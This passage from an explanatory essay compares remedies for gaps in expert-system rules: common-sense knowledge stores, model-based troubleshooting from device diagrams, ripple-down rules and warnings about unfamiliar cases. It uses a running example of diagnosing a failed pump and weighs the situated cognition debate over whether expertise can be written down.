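Language models partly test Lenat's idea, because they acquired much everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it by hand. But in the tests described earlier, models often invented a missing detail instead of asking for it. That result supports Brachman and Levesque's distinction between having everyday knowledge and using it at the right time.

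Some researchers still want a successor to Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) argues that the lack of large stores of common sense holds back practical applications. It also raises the question of how far a user would get with something simpler that had no everyday knowledge. In the pump case, the user might have got quite far, since a few sentences about start buttons would have prevented that mistake.

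### What if the program had a circuit diagram?

Bobrow and colleagues called MYCIN "shallow" because most of its chains of reasoning were short. They added that it had no account of how a disease produces its symptoms, and contrasted it with programs that reasoned from the principles of a field. To people who built such programs, rules were the wrong kind of knowledge. A rule such as R2 links a set of findings to a fault, but doesn't describe how the pump works.

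Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, surveyed programs that start from a description of a device's parts, how they connect, and how each should behave. These programs predict the reading at each point, compare it with the measured value, and look for parts whose failure could explain any difference.

In one example, two equal resistors are connected in series, with 10 volts at one end and 0 at the other. The point between them should be at 5 volts, but it measures 1. The prediction of 5 depended on both resistors having their stated values, so at least one must have a different value. The program can work this out without a rule about low readings.

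Suppose the pump's diagram shows the supply, the fuse, the thermal cut-out, the cable and the motor, in that order. With the supply on, each working part should pass on the 230 volts it receives. The cut-out has tripped, and the technician measures zero volts at the motor's terminals. The predicted voltage there depended on the fuse, the cut-out and the cable, so all three are suspects. Hamscher and Davis recommend choosing each new measurement to split the remaining suspects as evenly as possible.

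| Where the technician measures | Predicted | Measured | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor terminals | 230 V | 0 V | Fuse, cut-out, cable |
| Between the cut-out and the cable | 230 V | 0 V | Fuse, cut-out |
| Between the fuse and the cut-out | 230 V | 230 V | Cut-out |

If only one part has failed, it must be the cut-out. Nobody had to write a rule about tripped cut-outs or remember one during an interview, because the manufacturer knew what was in the pump and had included the cut-out in the diagram. The specialist never saw a tripped cut-out because the operators at his factory reset them, but that gap in his knowledge would no longer cause errors.

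Suppose the cut-out is missing from the diagram, perhaps because somebody fitted it later. The technician measures 230 volts just after the fuse and zero at the terminals. The diagram shows only the cable between those points, so the program diagnoses a faulty cable, as R2 did. Hamscher and Davis warn that any list of suspects is "only complete with respect to the model, not with respect to the real device".

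The program has one advantage over R2, which is that another measurement could show that its diagram is wrong. If the technician also measured at the near end of the cable, she would get zero. In the diagram, that end and the far side of the fuse are the same point, which can't be at both 230 volts and zero. However, the program already has a reading for that point, so it wouldn't ask her for another.

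Adding more parts to the model doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Hamscher and Davis point out that a circuit board can fail because of a crack in one of its metal tracks, which a program will find only if its model treats the track as a part. A board can also fail because a splash of solder joins two tracks that should be separate. That fault is an extra connection, not a broken part, and a model that listed every gap between tracks as a part would be enormous. The pump's worn cable is a similar fault, because the damaged insulation opens a path for the current that no diagram shows.

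Hamscher and Davis describe a partial solution: give the program a second model and a reason to switch to it. When the program can explain the symptoms with the simple model only as several unrelated failures, it tries a model that includes the physical layout, from which it can work out where stray connections might form. Two new fuses melting one after the other would be a good reason to switch. They leave open how a program should choose among several such models.

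A fault can also disappear before anyone measures it. Some cut-outs close again when the motor cools, so the technician finds every voltage as predicted and leaves, and the pump stops again an hour later. Hamscher and Davis call this difficulty hidden state, which means that a part's behaviour depends on earlier conditions that nobody can now observe. Their example is a memory chip with 1,024 stored values, of which a program can inspect only one at a time. If the missing history is needed to decide between two suspected causes, better reasoning can't tell them apart.

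These programs were also slow. Bobrow and colleagues reported in 1986 that systems reasoning from first principles took such small steps that only researchers used them. Hamscher and Davis mention two programs that handled devices with about 2,000 and 10,000 components, but they succeeded largely because the components had few connections and the signals mostly ran one way.

Medicine has a more basic difficulty, because nobody has a complete diagram of a patient. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, reports a test of a published model of how the body regulates glucose. Feldman and Compton found that the model could explain 69% of the known observations. When Menzies repeated the work with a method that could handle more of the observations, the figure fell to 55%. The scientist who had proposed the model had missed these errors and found them new and exciting. A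 program that used the model to diagnose patients would have had the same errors.

The case against shallow rules is fairly good for diagnosing machines. A program can use a diagram to find possible faults without relying on anyone's memory, although the diagram can also have gaps. The case is much weaker for diagnosing patients, because medical researchers are still working out the mechanisms that the model would have to describe.

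### What if nobody tried to finish the rules first?

In Sydney, Paul Compton and his colleagues came to a different explanation while maintaining the expert system Garvan ES-1. It interpreted results from a laboratory analyser that stayed the same throughout the project, yet according to Menzies its rules never stabilised. Rules that started simple became long and confusing, and even after years of maintenance there was always another important correction to make.

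Compton and Jansen (1990) concluded that builders were wrong to expect a correct design at the start. According to Menzies, they argued that it is more realistic to let specialists correct a program's mistakes as they come up, in the context of the case that exposed them. Compton's method for this is called ripple-down rules.

The method starts with a single rule that applies to every case and gives no diagnosis. For the pump, the first case might be a dead motor with zero voltage, an intact fuse and a cold casing. The specialist finds a broken cable. He adds an exception to the first rule: if the voltage is zero and the fuse is intact, the cable is broken. The program stores the case with the exception.

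The answers for the next pump are the same, except that its casing is hot. The program diagnoses a broken cable, and the specialist corrects the diagnosis to a tripped cut-out. The program then shows him how this case differs from the stored one, and he picks the hot casing as the reason. The new exception applies only where the program would otherwise have diagnosed a broken cable. He can't rearrange the older rules, and he doesn't need to understand them. An engineer tidying the original knowledge base could break R2 by moving a condition, but here each change only adds to the end of a branch.

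The best evidence for the method comes from PIERS, a program at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney that interpreted laboratory results. Menzies reports that it covered 20% of human biochemistry and that its diagnoses were 99% accurate. A ripple-down system with 2,000 rules took only a few minutes a day to maintain. The specialists added the rules themselves, which is why the title of a paper Menzies cites describes PIERS as an expert system "without knowledge engineers".

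These figures are impressive for a program in daily use, but Menzies doesn't explain how accuracy was measured. If the specialists who wrote the exceptions also judged the results, they may have missed the same things the program did. Menzies also worked at the same university as Compton and was sympathetic to the method.

The laboratory also made PIERS easier to run. An analyser supplied the measurements, so no technician had to interpret a question. The group that paid for PIERS expected a specialist to review its diagnoses every day and change some of the rules, and it permanently budgeted for this. A factory that bought the pump program because it had no specialist could not have done the same.

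Ripple-down rules can repair a gap in the rules quickly, but the method also needs the program's records to show a difference between cases. If the records don't include the casing temperature, the second pump looks identical to the first, and the specialist has no difference to pick. Someone would first have to realise that the temperature mattered and add a question about it.

One rule also can't use another's conclusion, so a program of this kind could not have built MYCIN's chains of reasoning from the site of a sample to the need for treatment. If the same exception applies in several branches, the specialist may have to enter it in each one.

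### Could the program give a warning?

The daily review was the time-consuming part of this arrangement, and the specialist spent most of it on correct diagnoses. A program that could pick out the doubtful diagnoses would save the specialist a lot of reading.

Compton and three colleagues tried this in 1996. Their program recorded every case it processed and warned when a new case differed enough from earlier ones that had followed the same path through the rules. Dazeley and Kang (2004), in *Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*, report the results on the Garvan data set. The program was wrong in 2.6% of cases. It gave a warning for about 92% of those errors, but it did so for 17% of all cases.

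In a thousand cases, that means 26 errors, of which the program would flag 24. It would give 170 warnings, and only about one in seven would point to a real error. The specialist would still benefit, because he would read 170 cases instead of a thousand and miss two errors. Dazeley and Kang considered this too weak for most applications.

Their own version uses the rules to judge whether a case is familiar. It works with an extension of ripple-down rules in which a case can receive several diagnoses. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, receives the list of rules that applied to the case. Over time it learns which combinations the specialist tends to leave alone and which he corrects. An unfamiliar combination gets a low score and triggers a warning. The program doesn't have to store and compare every past case.

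In Dazeley and Kang's test, the program gave a warning for 97.73% of its errors, while fewer than 8% of cases triggered one. But the cases were randomly generated, and a second program replaced the human specialist, using randomly chosen weights to decide which diagnoses were correct. This simulated expert checked every case and was always consistent. A real specialist who received few warnings might stop reading the other cases, leaving the errors the program hadn't flagged uncorrected. Dazeley and Kang describe the results as preliminary and call for tests with real data and users.

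The simulated expert also hides a more serious limit. A program can recognise an unusual case only from the information it has. The pump with the tripped cut-out and a pump with a broken cable both give the program a dead motor, zero voltage and a whole fuse. That combination is familiar, so the program would give no warning. Such a method should work best for strange combinations of findings, and worst when a missing cause produces findings like those of a common one.

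### Can anyone write expertise down?

A more radical explanation holds that a written description can't capture expertise, and that these remedies all try to improve such a description. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human knowledge depends too much on context to be reproduced in symbols. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in Menzies's summary, held that people use symbols to coordinate with one another, and that it is a mistake to assume the same symbols produce their moment-to-moment behaviour. They thought computers were better suited to helping people communicate than to modelling how they think.

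Clancey, who had spent years on MYCIN's rules, came to a similar view. He argued that the brain processes that guide an action are "created during activity, not retrieved and rotely applied". On this account, a physician who explains her diagnosis is composing a description of what she did, and the explanation may change how she handles the next patient. Suchman's work on instructions was part of the same movement, which became known as situated cognition.

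Menzies gives an example from Luc Steels of an expert who could not solve a problem over the telephone but solved it as soon as he walked into the room. If his knowledge had been a set of rules, he should have been able to ask for the facts needed to apply them. He apparently didn't know which facts to ask for until he saw them.

The example has a simpler explanation, though. He may have noticed something that nobody had thought to mention on the telephone, such as scorched insulation. In that case the call had left out a fact he needed, and he could have written the rule down afterwards. The story would support the radical view only if he still couldn't say what had given him the answer.

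Experts do have trouble with their own written knowledge. In an experiment by Mildred Shaw, geologists built knowledge bases for the same subject and reviewed them twelve weeks later. Menzies reports that one geologist understood only three-fifths of her own knowledge base. She understood 31.2% of a colleague's and agreed with 8.3% of it. These results are for one expert, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a specialist's rules record what she thought on a particular occasion and that a second specialist would have trouble checking them.

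Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon (1993) defended the older view. According to Menzies, they argued that programs working with symbols had already reproduced much of what experts do. They called it "preposterous" to claim, as Philip Agre had, that nobody had yet described a system capable of intelligent action. They also complained that they could not tell what Clancey's theory predicted or what experiment could test it.

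Working systems are good evidence against the claim that symbols can't produce expert performance. R1 configured computers with written rules, however the people who had done the job before reasoned. MYCIN, which is also on Menzies's list of apparent successes, is a less useful example because it matched specialists on summaries that other people had prepared, and the argument from context is mostly about the work of preparing such summaries.

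Menzies thinks the dispute conflates a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that builders should replace symbols with some other kind of mechanism. The weak claim is that people's knowledge changes as they use it, so any written version will need continual revision. He rejects the strong claim and accepts the weak one. In his view, Vera and Simon's arguments count only against the strong claim, because a working system shows that rules can do the job but not how hard they were to write or keep up to date.

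He also gives a reason to distrust claims that something can't be written down. In 1984 Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built R1) asked the researcher who had developed a theory of physical processes to state it in logic, and by 1987 he had decided this was impossible. Other researchers later translated the theory into a program that turned out to be a standard application of logical constraints.

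Clancey warned knowledge engineers against applying his ideas too directly and told them not to confuse practical questions about building their systems with questions about the nature of human intelligence. He also accepted that written descriptions help people plan and reflect on what they have done. Someone could agree with everything he wrote about the brain and still build a useful pump program.

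Opponents of the weak claim argue that if knowledge depended so heavily on context, builders would gain little by reusing parts of old systems. Menzies cites a study by Marques and colleagues of nine applications, which took 1 to 17 days to build with ready-made components and 63 to 250 days without them. He replies that the study didn't control the quality of the finished programs well enough to settle the question, but a difference that large is hard to ignore.

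### Where do the explanations predict different results?

Trying each remedy on the pump cases would distinguish between some of these explanations, because the remedies should succeed on different cases. The table shows the likely result the first time each case comes up.

| Case | Store of common sense | Model of the device | Ripple-down rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician releases the start button before measuring | May check that the pump is on | Correct if the diagram includes the button | Wrong |
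| The cut-out has tripped | Wrong without facts about this pump | Correct if the diagram includes the cut-out | Wrong |
| The technician inspects the other pump's fuse | Wrong | Correct, from the voltages | Wrong |
| A short circuit in the cable melts the new fuse | May suspect a deeper cause | Wrong unless the model allows for stray connections | Wrong |

Ripple-down rules look poor here because their advantage comes later. Once a specialist had corrected a case, the program should get similar ones right, provided that its records contained something to distinguish them from other cases. Programs using the other remedies would repeat the mistake until somebody changed the store or the diagram. A fair comparison would therefore run for months and count repeated errors separately from new ones. It would also need the same technicians and questions for every version, since changing the machine's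 role, as a critiquing system does, could matter more than changing its knowledge.

Menzies proposed an experiment on timing in which several teams would build systems from the same specification. Some would complete most of the knowledge base before running it, and others would start with very little and add to it after each error. He would test all the systems on independently collected observations to see which method produced more good knowledge sooner. He would also plot how much of the good knowledge changed with each month of use. If the curve flattened quickly, the weak claim would not matter in practice.

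The evidence from Garvan ES-1 can't settle this question, because the hospital retired the system while its growth still fitted either a straight line, as the weak claim predicts, or a curve that was slowly levelling off.

Rare faults can also keep a knowledge base growing for years, so a straight line would not have been conclusive either. In the earlier example, 20 rare causes were each responsible for one breakdown in 200. At a factory with 100 breakdowns a year, the specialist would on average have met 8 of these causes after one year, 13 after two and 17 after four. He would still be adding rules in the fifth year, although neither the pumps nor his knowledge of them had changed. With a wider range of rare causes, the growth would last longer and look straighter.

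A better test would be to give the specialist his old cases again without showing him his earlier diagnoses. If rare faults explain the growth, he should mostly repeat those diagnoses, and the new rules should cover kinds of breakdown that were new to him. If using knowledge changes it, he should overturn a fair number of them. Shaw's geologists come closest to this test, but they reviewed rules they had written rather than cases they had solved. A specialist may be puzzled by the wording of his own rule and still give the same diagnosis when he sees the same pump.
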